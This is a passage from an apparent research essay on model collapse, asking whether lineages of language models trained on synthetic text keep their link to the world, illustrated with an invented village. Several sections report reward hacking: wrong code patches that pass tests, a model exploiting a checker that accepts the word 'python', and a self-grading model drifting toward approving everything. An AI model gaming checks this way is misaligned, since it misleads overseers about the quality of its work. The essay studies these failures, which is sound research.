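| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which words the teacher uses together | Human beliefs, if they decide what passes | Unclear, since no human belief needs to decide the reward |
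| Cojocariu | Patterns in text | Patterns in text | Probably still not the world |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | The world, where a state helps to answer questions | The same | The same |
| Williams | The teacher's text, unless the student exploits a match with the world | Possibly the world, if the student exploits the match | More likely the world, on the same condition |

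The student trained on checked text has the same loss function as the student trained on raw text, but it passes the test from the frog example. If the bridge had only three arches, the check would have removed "five", and training would not have strengthened the states that led to it. The argument covers only statements that someone has checked, and it requires a record that doesn't share the teacher's mistakes.

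Training on the results of tests and experiments links a model's states to the world more directly, because a result can contradict both the teacher and the people who set the task. But this training selects for whatever raises the reward. If the model can write a program that passes its tests by exploiting a flaw in them, the states that help the model do so have the function of tracking the flaw.

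Cojocariu would probably deny that even this student is connected to the world. He thinks such a connection develops through an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it, one after another and from a particular place. He denies that training on large batches of data in parallel can produce one, even if the data come from a camera.

A single model can have all three histories. Many students start from a model already trained on human text, and Tsatsos's probes suggest that distillation can leave some of the earlier states usable. Later rewards may give new functions to the states a student uses for programming, but if no rewarded task involves Varnley, the state behind its answer about the arches keeps whatever function its earlier training gave it.

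## How fresh data and checks bring the world back in

A lineage of models can get new information about Varnley from new text about the village, or from someone who checks text its models have already written. Suppose a teacher model writes 100 quiz answers about the bridge, of which 80 give five arches and 20 give three. A walker who has just counted the arches deletes the 20. A student model trained on the remaining answers learns the walker's count, even though the walker wrote none of them.

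### What a selector can add

The data processing inequality implies that a model's text can't carry more information about the world than the model's sources did. The walker's choices depend on the bridge itself, so the walker counts as another source. A yes-or-no verdict on one answer adds at most one bit, but verdicts on thousands can add a great deal.

Suppose a program keeps only the answers to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. It also deletes the 20, but it would have deleted the same 20 if the bridge had three arches. Its choices depend only on the teacher, so the text it keeps can't carry more information about the bridge than the teacher had. The text may still become more accurate, as it can at a low sampling temperature.

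Most real checkers make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that a checker keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The share of kept answers that are right is then

(1 − p)φ / [(1 − p)φ + pψ]

If the checker keeps right and wrong answers equally often, the share of kept answers that are right stays at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's error rate. Suppose a model puts 60 per cent of villages on the wrong bank of a river, and a checker keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the kept answers are then right, compared with 40 per cent before checking.

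In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data selected this way reaches the best possible accuracy if *p* is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), which is 75 per cent in this example. Above that point, wrong answers outnumber right ones among those kept, and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. A mediocre checker can therefore be good enough. But the classifier succeeds by finding a rule that many cases share. No such rule gives the number of arches in Varnley's bridge, so right answers about other bridges can't correct a wrong answer about this one that the checker fails to reject.

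Feng and colleagues also tested a small model on eigenvalues, numbers a computer can calculate exactly from a grid of other numbers. For each grid, the model produced 50 candidate answers. At least one was within 1 per cent of the true value in 60.4 per cent of cases, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close in only 19.2 per cent. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that produced them. Training only on answers that passed an exact check nearly doubled accuracy.

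That check needed only the grid, but checking the number of arches requires access to the bridge or to a record of it.

### Filters that prefer typical text

Developers often filter synthetic text by the probability a language model assigns to it or by how closely it resembles existing text. Le calls such filters conformist, a term from research on social learning for copying whatever is common. Le tested one on a lineage of OPT-125m models that received no fresh text. Each generation produced twice as much Wikipedia-style text as was needed to train the next, and Le discarded half.

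When Le kept the half that was most probable under the model, only 5 per cent of the rare words remained after ten generations. With a random half, 57 per cent remained, about as many as with no filter. Keeping the most probable half also made the models' own writing much more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for the random half.

In the simpler word-trigram lineages, filtering by the model's own probabilities did no more harm than discarding text at random. But a filter based on a second model, trained on part of Darwin's book that the lineage never saw, left only 2 per cent of the rare words after twelve generations. This filter measured only how closely a passage resembled that human text, and rare words make a passage less typical whether or not it is true. A page that names the Cold Lady would score worse than one that just mentions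 a spring.

Reversing the filter's preference to favour rare words kept 56 per cent of them in the Darwin lineage. But the models predicted human text less well than they did with no filter, because the filter also kept the errors around those words. Le did not test any filter that compares text with the facts.

### Filters that test whether text communicates

A filter can instead select passages by what a reader could learn from them. Guo and colleagues tried this in the ten-generation experiment in which rare sentence constructions disappeared. They also measured how systematically the form of sentences maps to their meaning. For many pairs of sentences, they calculated how far apart the two were in meaning, based on who does what to whom, and how far apart they were in grammatical pattern. Their score is the rank correlation between these two distances, so it is high when sentences with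 similar meanings also have similar forms. For example, "The clerk sent a letter to the walker" and "The council sent a bill to the school" are close in both respects.

One study compared three ways of choosing each generation's training text: keeping everything, keeping a random 70 per cent, and keeping the 70 per cent that did best on three tasks. For these tasks, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with one another, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. For the LLaMA-2-7B lineage, human text scored 0.43.

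| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theory based on laboratory experiments in which people learn an artificial language from one another. Repeated learning favours simple patterns, so a language at first loses exceptions and becomes more systematic. If nobody needs to understand it, it keeps getting simpler until it no longer marks useful distinctions.

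The early rise may only reflect the removal of noise from the original human text. To rule this out, they started another lineage from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against the noise explanation.

The benefit of the task-based filter is better supported. The filter kept the score at 0.47 both in a Mistral-7B lineage and when Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, did the rating. It also reduced the loss of irregular verb forms over ten generations from 43 to 15 per cent. The experiment measured this score only in English and didn't separate the effects of the three tasks.

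None of the tasks tests whether a passage is true. A clear, consistent page about Varnley's three-arched bridge would pass them all. The filter preserves the language a model would need to state the facts about Varnley, but it can't restore a fact that the lineage has lost.

### When words change their meaning

An older experiment shows that words can lose their ordinary meanings even when communication succeeds. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two small translation models together, one to turn French into English and the other to turn that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations, but the joint training rewarded only the German result. The table gives scores for word overlap with human translations, where higher is better.

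| Training | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for English-like text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added rewards for English-like text and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the German reward alone, the translations improved but the English deteriorated. For example, the French-to-English model wrote "punk" in 15 of 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", yet the other model produced "kind", the German for "child". The English sentences still passed on the information, although they were false in ordinary English.

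One could argue that, between these two models, "punk" had come to stand for children. Koch's account allows for this, because the reward gave an old word a new use instead of continuing its existing use.

The reward for English-like text, which works like a preference for typical text, made the English much more fluent but didn't fully prevent such swaps. Lee and colleagues saw none after they also rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene. The picture-matching model had learned from captions written by people, so the link between the word "child" and pictures of children still came from human usage.

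### What different checkers have access to

Human readers can check a statement against the village itself only if they go there or already know it, and most readers of a travel guide do neither.

A retrieved document can supply information the generator has lost. A checker that consults the gazetteer can reject "three arches", but it can't detect that the school closed after the gazetteer was published. Davidson and colleagues point out that retrieval increasingly relies on sources written by models. A checker could then accept an error because its source contains a copy of the same error.

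Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used to reward models. They note that Lean, a widely used program that verifies every step of a formal proof, certifies that the proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Somebody still has to check that the symbols stand for what the mathematician had in mind.

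Code tests run a program and check what it does, but they cover only the cases someone thought to test. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from a software benchmark. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference often reject correct answers. Of 226,000 answers that such checks had rejected, 38.5 per cent were right, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, format or notation.

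Experiments and measurements are the most direct checks on claims about the physical world. Someone who visits Varnley can see that the school has closed, even if every document lists 31 pupils there. Such checks are often slow and expensive, and visiting the school doesn't test claims about the spring.

Other models can contribute what they have learned from different sources, but a more capable model isn't always a better selector. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected among Llama-2's summaries at about chance level. Llama-2 selected better from its own summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that it favoured articles that were easy to learn from, and note that the pool included articles absent from its training data, which brought in new information.

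Several judges may also make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent evidence as two.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit predictable ones. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a reliable checker.

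Even without exploitation, a lineage that uses the same checker repeatedly takes on its errors. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear regression, with a checker that accepts data close enough to its own predictions. At first, filtering improves the model by removing random error, but over many rounds the model's estimate converges on the checker's own central estimate. Making the checker stricter changes how fast this happens but not the final result. If a parish clerk who wrongly remembers three arches checks every generation's text, the lineage will probably settle on three.

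The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

### Whether a model can be its own checker

A model might recognise the name of Varnley's spring in a list but fail to produce it when asked. Its weights would then contain information that its answers lack, so it could improve a student's training text by checking its own answers. This could reduce what the lineage loses in copying, but it couldn't add anything about Varnley that the weights didn't already contain.

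Davidson and colleagues found such a difference in all the open models they trained on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a new fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other facts, they kept the ability to recognise it for longer than the ability to produce it. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. By the formula above, a checker this good would raise the share of right answers from 50 to 87 per cent.

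That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in accuracy when a model filters or reweights its own answers. On 3,610 factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, including one with 72 billion weights.

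The same large model did much better on small Sudoku puzzles, where selection raised its accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent. A model can check a Sudoku solution using only the rules, but nothing in the question "how many arches?" helps it check its answer. Even on school mathematics, where self-checking did help, the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds of retraining. By then the models' answers had also become less varied, and Song and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

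Distillation can make a model worse at checking statements. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. A student model used to filter the next generation's training text might therefore let through errors that its teacher would have caught.

Another risk of using a model's own verdicts as a reward is that, if the same weights write and grade the answers, training can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way without safeguards drifted towards approving everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

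Majority voting is an alternative that rewards the answer a model gives most often. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable under this reward in long training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), however, found that on problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would explain. Training on the true answers still produced better results.

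### Who writes the fresh data

If a model will answer their questions, people may stop finding things out for themselves, and so stop writing about them. Le models the choice between finding out and asking the model. Between one model and the next, each fact changes with probability *u*. A right answer is worth 1 to the person who needs it. Finding out costs *c* and always gives the right answer, so it is worth 1 − *c*. Asking the model is free and gives the right answer with probability *a*, so it is worth *a* on average. People write down what they found or what the model told them, and the next model trains on that text.

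If the model is right more often than 1 − *c*, asking pays better, so more people ask. Less fresh text then reaches the next model, and its accuracy falls. If the model is right less often than 1 − *c*, more people find out for themselves and accuracy recovers. The process settles at

a = 1 − c

Suppose finding out costs 0.3 and 5 per cent of facts change between models. The model ends up right 70 per cent of the time. If copying is otherwise perfect, the fresh share of the training text is

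f = u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)] = 0.035 / 0.285 ≈ 0.12

People who ask the model and people who find out for themselves both end up with 0.7, the same as everyone would get without the model. Training the model better wouldn't change this in the long run, because more people would rely on a more accurate model until the advantage disappeared.

The result depends on everyone needing the same effort to find the answer. If the effort varies, people who need more of it do benefit from the model. Easy checking also helps. If people can check the model's answer with an effort of 0.05, and find the answer themselves when the model is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93 per cent, because checkers write down corrected answers.

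Le confirmed these results in simulations of the same model but has not tested them with real users or trained language models. The model also assumes that people write down what they learn. Varnley's villagers see the bridge every day, but a new count of its arches reaches a training corpus only if one of them publishes it.

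## How a weakened link to the world could be measured

Reference, information and accuracy need different tests. Testing accuracy requires only comparing a model's answers with a record of the facts. Testing information also requires examining the model's internal states. Reference is hardest to test because it may depend on where a name came from, which the model's current output doesn't show.

### Counting right, stale, wrong and missing answers

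An average score over all questions can hide the loss of rare facts. Suppose a test has 900 questions about facts that human text states hundreds of times and 100 about facts it states three times. A lineage that keeps every common fact and loses every rare one still scores 90 per cent. Testers should therefore group the questions by how often human text states the answer and report a score for each group.

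The groups should be based on actual counts, because "rare" means different things for different subjects. In the natural text that *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) used, countries had between 26 and 165,998 mentions, while people had between 0 and 9,598. A country that is rare among countries may have more mentions than most people. Counting a name also overstates how often text gives a particular fact, since a page can mention Varnley without giving the number of arches.

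Testers also need to sort wrong or missing answers by type. After the school closes, "31 pupils" is stale, "60 pupils" was never true, and "it has a small school" gives no number. A missing answer suggests that the fact was lost in copying, and a stale answer suggests that the training text never included the change. An answer that was never true suggests that the model guessed or confused the place with another. Testers have to allow for random guesses that happen to match an old value, as in Le's fact world.

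### Reading facts out of internal states

Testers can estimate how many bits of information a model's answers carry about the true values by tabulating one against the other, but small samples inflate the estimate. With 2,000 villages spread evenly over 50 rivers, the answers of a model that named rivers at random would appear to carry nearly one bit out of a possible 5.6. To correct for this, testers can shuffle the answers among the villages, repeat the calculation, and subtract the result from the original estimate.

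A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. A tester can look for it by recording the model's internal state as it processes each village's name and training a probe to predict the village's map coordinates from that state. The test should use villages left out of the probe's training, because a large enough probe can memorise any list of places, even one with the coordinates shuffled. The tester should also run the same test on an untrained copy of the network. If villages ending in "-leigh" cluster in the north, a probe can locate them from their spelling alone, so it will do well on the untrained copy too.

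Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (October 2026) warned in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't organise its states around the property being probed. In their simulation, a probe recovered two coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random weights once the network had about 100 features. A rich enough set of features lets a probe read out almost any smooth property of the input, even if the network has learned nothing.

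They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawings of people and animals. The probe explained 88 per cent of the variation in the figures' positions. With the same settings it explained 33 per cent for an untrained network, and with better settings 66 per cent. They propose three further tests:

- Predict the states from the positions instead of the positions from the states. Positions explained 18 per cent of the variation in DINOv3's states and 2 per cent in the untrained network's.
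- Check whether the directions in which the states vary most are the ones that follow the positions.
- Train the probe on one drawing style and test it on another. The correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues say the tests would also work for language models, but they tried them only on image models. In a test of a lineage, the style could change from gazetteer entries to travel guides.

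A state can be about Varnley's location and still score low on the test that predicts states from positions, because location may be only a small part of what the model represents about the village. In the DINOv3 family, probes were more accurate on the larger models, but position accounted for a smaller share of the variation in those models' representations. The untrained control and the change of style matter more here, because they show whether the information came from training and whether it is available in more than one kind of text.

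Testers should use both the first model's probe and a newly trained one on each later generation. If only the new probe works, the information has survived in a different form. Tsatsos's probes kept working after distillation even though the states had rotated, but that may not always be the case.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Information that a probe can read may play no part in the model's answers. To check, a tester can shift the model's state for Varnley along the probe's direction, from east to west, then ask the model whether people there see the sun rise over the river. If the model uses the information, its answer should change after this shift but not after an equally large one in a random direction.

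Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used a stronger control. They trained small models on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements did not include the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities, using groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on groups that mixed the two. In one version, they also fed each city's true coordinates into the model throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed groups rose from 17 to 90 per cent. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17 per cent, so the gain came from the correct layout rather than from each city merely having a distinct label.

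Yang and Park also found that copying a model's outputs may not copy its internal map. They took a model that did badly on the mixed groups and trained it to match the next-token probabilities of one that did well. The two models' top choices then agreed 83 or 84 per cent of the time, up from 81, but the trained model's accuracy on the mixed groups stayed at 7 per cent. Training two such models to match the good model's internal states instead raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. Two generations of a lineage could therefore write nearly the same text about Varnley's region while only one has a usable map of it.

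Chance differences between training runs can also affect the results. Yang and Park trained 278 models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. The models predicted text about equally well, but their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. A researcher comparing one model with its successor could easily mistake a difference of this kind for damage from synthetic text, so each generation needs several training runs.

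### Editing the source and retraining

Probes and questions show what a model contains, but not where it came from. To find out, a tester can change the human documents and train the whole lineage again. Suppose the tester changes "five arches" to "seven" in all three human pages about Varnley. The dependence of the last model's answer on those pages is

D = P(answers "seven" | edited pages) − P(answers "seven" | original pages)

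If the last model answers "seven" in 64 per cent of the lineages trained on edited pages and 4 per cent of the others, D is 0.60. The tester can also probe the same models for the number of arches, to see whether their internal states change with the edit even when their answers don't.

*DATE-LM* (2025) uses a similar procedure within a single model. It plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removes the ten documents that seem most responsible for each false answer, retrains the model and counts how often the false answer still appears. The method could in principle be used on a lineage, but every generation would need retraining.

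A second edit can test where the name came from. The tester changes "Varnley" in the human pages to "Varnlow", which is about as easy to confuse with Varnleigh, and retrains the models. If the last model now writes about Varnlow, it got the name from the pages about the village. If it still writes "Varnley" just as often, the name came from somewhere else, perhaps as a misspelling of Varnleigh. The edits can give different results because a lineage could keep the village's name while every fact it attaches to that name comes from the town, as happened with Madagascar.

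On Kripke's account the origin of the name matters most, and on Evans's the source of the facts matters more.

Both edits leave the village unchanged, so they test only the link from the documents to the last model. Our evidence for the link from the village to the documents is what we know about the gazetteer's compilers, the council and the walker. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls an output answerable to a thing if a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, and distinguishes two kinds of answerability. A trained model has derivative answerability if it inherits it from people who corrected their own texts, and this is the kind that source edits measure. Live answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch can change the output. Testing it would mean closing the school after training and seeing whether the model, given a search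 tool, finds the council's notice and stops answering "31 pupils". Reynolds argues that a model's words could refer perfectly well without such a route.

A simpler test would be to describe the village and the town without naming them and ask the last model which is Varnley. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that we judge what other people refer to in much the same way, by how they answer questions, accept corrections and recognise a subject when it comes up again. But a model could fail this test and still refer to the village, just as Kripke's man in the market place still refers to Feynman.

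### Tracing an answer back to documents

Retraining is expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking its results by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one graphics processor. Influence functions try to estimate the effect without retraining. For an answer *q* and one of *n* training documents *d*, the standard approximation for how much removing *d* would raise the loss on *q* is

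(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where each ∇L describes how a loss responds to small changes in the weights and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A document ranks highly if learning it pushed the weights in a direction that also made the answer more likely.

A document that a tracing method ranks highly may not contain the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that it may instead share a feature with the question that tends to occur alongside the fact, and cites earlier findings that influence functions respond largely to surface structure. For a question about Varnley's arches, they might pick out a page about another village's bridge because its sentences have the same structure. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that any one method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose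 whichever method supports their claim. In *DATE-LM*, however, removing the documents that tracing methods ranked highest reduced the planted false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data. A match shows that the training data contained those words, but the model might have written them without that document. The tool also finds no match when the model states a fact from its training data in different words.

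The search is also harder across a lineage of models, because if the third model never trained on the gazetteer, its training data won't contain it. The tester would find a quiz question, then have to identify the model that wrote it and search that model's data. Few developers publish enough information for anyone to do this, and an error at any stage would send the rest of the search to the wrong documents.

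### Why collapse scores don't measure reference

Researchers usually track a lineage of models with scores that don't require a list of facts. Perplexity on human text is the most sensitive of these scores to accuracy, but a single fact barely changes it. If a model's probability for "five" falls from 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a 1,000-token page rises by less than half a per cent.

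Other scores look only at the model's own text or states. Variety may be the number of different three-word sequences in a sample. Effective rank counts roughly how many directions a set of states spreads over. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total spread in direction *i*, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which equals ten when the states spread evenly over ten directions. Balestriero, Van Assel and colleagues (2025), in *stable-pretraining-v1*, include a rank score of this kind, RankMe, in a software library for detecting when a model's states shrink onto a few directions.

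Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, designed a score specifically for model collapse. A fixed sentence encoder, which isn't part of the lineage, turns each of the model's responses into a vector *v* of 384 numbers. With *n* responses, the score is

log det(G + δI) − 384 log n, where G = Σ vvᵀ

and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant measures the volume that the vectors fill, so the score falls as responses become more alike. Gu and colleagues ran two lineages for 50 generations on technical documentation. The score fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the same base model and by 1,537 when each inherited its predecessor's weights. Averaged over the 384 directions, the squared spread fell to about 67 per cent of its original value in the restarting lineage and to about 2 per cent in the inheriting one. A more cautious version of the score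 hardly moved in the inheriting lineage, which Gu and colleagues regard as a sign of early collapse.

The SIGMA score can detect that responses are becoming alike, but it can't detect which response goes with which question. G is a sum over all the responses, so their order makes no difference. If a model answers "five arches" for Varnley and "three arches" for Varnleigh, and its successor swaps them, the score stays the same. More generally, the same text could be true of one river valley and false of another. A score calculated from the text alone is the same in both cases, so it can't measure the text's relation to either.

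A model's outputs can become less varied without losing reference or accuracy. For example, a model might describe every village in one fixed pattern, giving its name, its river bank and the number of arches, with every detail right. Outputs can also become less factually accurate while staying varied, as happened in Bhandari and Lingthep's medical experiment.

Testing a model on labelled examples can reveal damage that a score based only on the model's own output would miss. Balestriero and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on synthetic images and tested it on photographs of 100 kinds of things. Its accuracy fell from 77.7 to 59.0 per cent after one pass through the synthetic images and later settled near 50. They didn't train a comparison model on a similar number of real images, so some of the fall may come from the change in subject matter.

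### Forecasting the loss of rare things

Running a lineage for many generations just to see what disappears is slow. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, published a shortcut in November. After a few short trial lineages, they train many separate models for one generation each, on data with different numbers of rare examples, and record how many rare examples each model produces. This gives a table *P* of the chances of moving from one count to another in a single generation. The estimated risk after six generations is then

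R = μ P₀ P₁ P₂ P₃ P₄ P₅ h

where μ holds the probabilities of the starting counts and *h* gives, for each final count, the chance that the last model fails. A model fails if the share of typical rare examples in its output is less than half the original share.

The method was tested on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare kind. In one setting, each generation trained on 72 real images and 56 synthetic ones with some added noise. The forecast risk of failure was 34.6 per cent, and 35.4 per cent of 192 actual lineages failed. On two-dimensional test data, the forecasts for nine of ten kinds of generator had average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error for the tenth was 16.4 points because its behaviour kept changing from one generation to the next, which could not be detected from any single generation.

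In the same picture experiment, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Some of the "bags" were probably distorted T-shirts. Similarly, the number of pages that mention Varnley could stay the same while fewer of them describe the village. Nobody has tried the method on language models. To use it for facts, someone would first have to decide which statements to count, and the forecast would cover how often those statements appear, not what the name in them refers to.

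### What detectors of synthetic text can establish

A detector can help estimate how much of a corpus models wrote. Myakala and colleagues score a whole corpus by how far its vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability to several small models differ from those of older human text. A threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean documents flagged 21 per cent of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones, most likely because it was set with only 15 documents of each kind. Setting it with 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4 and 7 per cent for every kind of text, although most of these test documents came from templates.

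The detector can't show how many generations of models lie behind a text, because it was never tested on output from later generations. It also can't establish whether a text is true. It could flag a model's faithful rewrite of the gazetteer's entry and pass the diary of a walker who miscounted the arches. Text written by a person can also depend on a model's output, since the person may have taken the facts from a chatbot and reworded them.

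Removing suspicious text can also remove facts. Myakala and colleagues put eight documents about invented things into a small corpus that was 70 per cent synthetic. Deleting the most suspicious three quarters of the corpus removed two of the eight documents in one test and three in another. A model trained on the remaining text recalled 75 per cent of the facts in the first test, down from 100, and 63 per cent in the second, down from 88.

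### An experiment on invented places

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that measures what names refer to across generations of models, though the search was limited and could have missed one. The nearest studies measure something else. Guo and colleagues tracked sentence constructions and how sentence form maps to meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed documents through chains of translations, without retraining between translations. Reynolds proposes tests of whether a system can correct its errors.

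An experiment on reference could have people explore a simulated river valley on a screen and name the places in it. Researchers would know exactly how each name began, and the names would have referents because the places would exist as parts of the simulation. Purely fictional names have no referents, so they couldn't be used to test whether a name's link to its referent weakens.

Suppose the valley has 1,000 places. Explorers describe 100 of them 50 times each, 300 of them ten times each and 600 of them three times each. That makes 9,800 short descriptions, which would take about 1,600 hours at ten minutes each. Every place has coordinates, a river bank, a bridge, a school and a spring with a local name. A hundred of the least-described places each have a name similar to that of a well-described place, as with Varnley and Varnleigh.

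The names should not hint at what they refer to. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which builds fictional worlds to test language models, includes a cycling city called Cycle Ridge. This is realistic, but a probe could predict the city's character from its name. The researchers should also check that the names are new, because some invented names will already exist by accident. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched a large training collection for its own invented names and found that the typical one appeared between zero and two times, depending on the type of name.

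The experiment compares five ways of training each generation:

- **Human text:** new descriptions from the explorers.
- **Rephrased text:** a model's rewrites of the original descriptions.
- **Replacement:** only the previous generation's output.
- **Accumulation:** the original descriptions and all earlier generations' output.
- **Distillation:** the previous generation's probabilities for each token of its own output.

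All the models also train on the same general English text, which never mentions the valley. Each generation starts from new random weights, so information about the valley can pass down only through the training data. Halfway through the experiment, half the schools change size, and only the human-text lineages receive descriptions written after the change. The other lineages should then give outdated answers about any of the changed schools whose sizes they have retained.

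The researchers run the whole experiment on three versions of the explorers' text: the original, one with altered facts, and one with altered names. In the version with altered facts, a village and its near-namesake get different new values, such as seven arches and nine, so the researchers can tell from an answer which place it came from. Eight generations, five runs of each, five training methods and three versions make 600 trained models, so the models have to be small. The researchers ask each model questions grouped by frequency, run the probe tests on it, and record perplexity, variety and the SIGMA score for comparison.

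The table shows what each theory would probably predict. Nobody has published predictions for such an experiment, so these are inferences.

| Theory | Result that matters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke, with Koch's view of training | Renaming a village changes the name the last model uses | Reference holds under all five methods, even where every fact is gone |
| Evans | More of what the last model writes under the name comes from the village than from any other place | Reference fails first under replacement, for little-described villages with a well-described near-namesake |
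| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training favoured a state because it carried information about the place | States track the valley best with human text, and are more likely to track only the previous model under replacement and distillation |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None, because models lack the required intentions | The models' names refer to nothing under any method |

The experiment could not decide which theory is right, because Kripke and Evans could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what a name refers to when the name comes from the village and most of the facts come from the town. But the researchers could count how many of the 100 easily confused villages end up like this, since the disagreement makes no difference to these lineages if none do. If many do, the researchers could show people both places, along with the last model's description of "Varnley", and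 ask whether the description is wrong about the village or right about the town.

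## What this means for data used to align models

Developers align a model by training it to behave as they intend, for example to be honest and to avoid causing harm. Other models now write much of the text used for this training, so the problems that affect facts about Varnley could also affect what a model learns about harm, honesty or consent. Claims about these concepts are harder to check than claims about the village, because anyone can go and count the arches, but people disagree about what would settle whether an act was harmful.

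### Where people and models enter the process

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published enough for readers to follow one such process from start to finish, beginning with written principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave in *Claude's Constitution*, and call the document the final authority on that vision. Even this document has both human and AI authors, since its author list includes "several Claude models".

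Models then turn the principles into training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. The team divided the constitution into sections, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised a user request for each. The model then drafted an answer under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote it with the relevant section in its prompt. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the result, so the teacher and the student were the same model.

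Developers can collect preferences between answers from people or, at lower cost, from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. A preference model learns to predict such choices, and its scores guide further training. Before release, the previous model, Mythos 5, judged the new model in about 4,100 simulated investigations.

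| Stage | What people contribute | What models contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Lead authorship | Contributions from several Claude models |
| Example conversations | The method and the instructions | Requests, answers and rewrites |
| Preference labels | Choices between answers | Choices, if the developer uses a model as labeller |
| Preference model | Labels to learn from | A score for each new answer |
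| Tests before release | Decisions about what to measure | Simulated users and verdicts |

A crowd worker's view that an answer is harmful can therefore pass into a preference model, then into Claude, and then into Claude's verdicts on its successor. The original label may also have come from a model. If a worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the dataset records the chatbot's judgement as a person's, and the next model learns from it.

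### What "consent" could stand for

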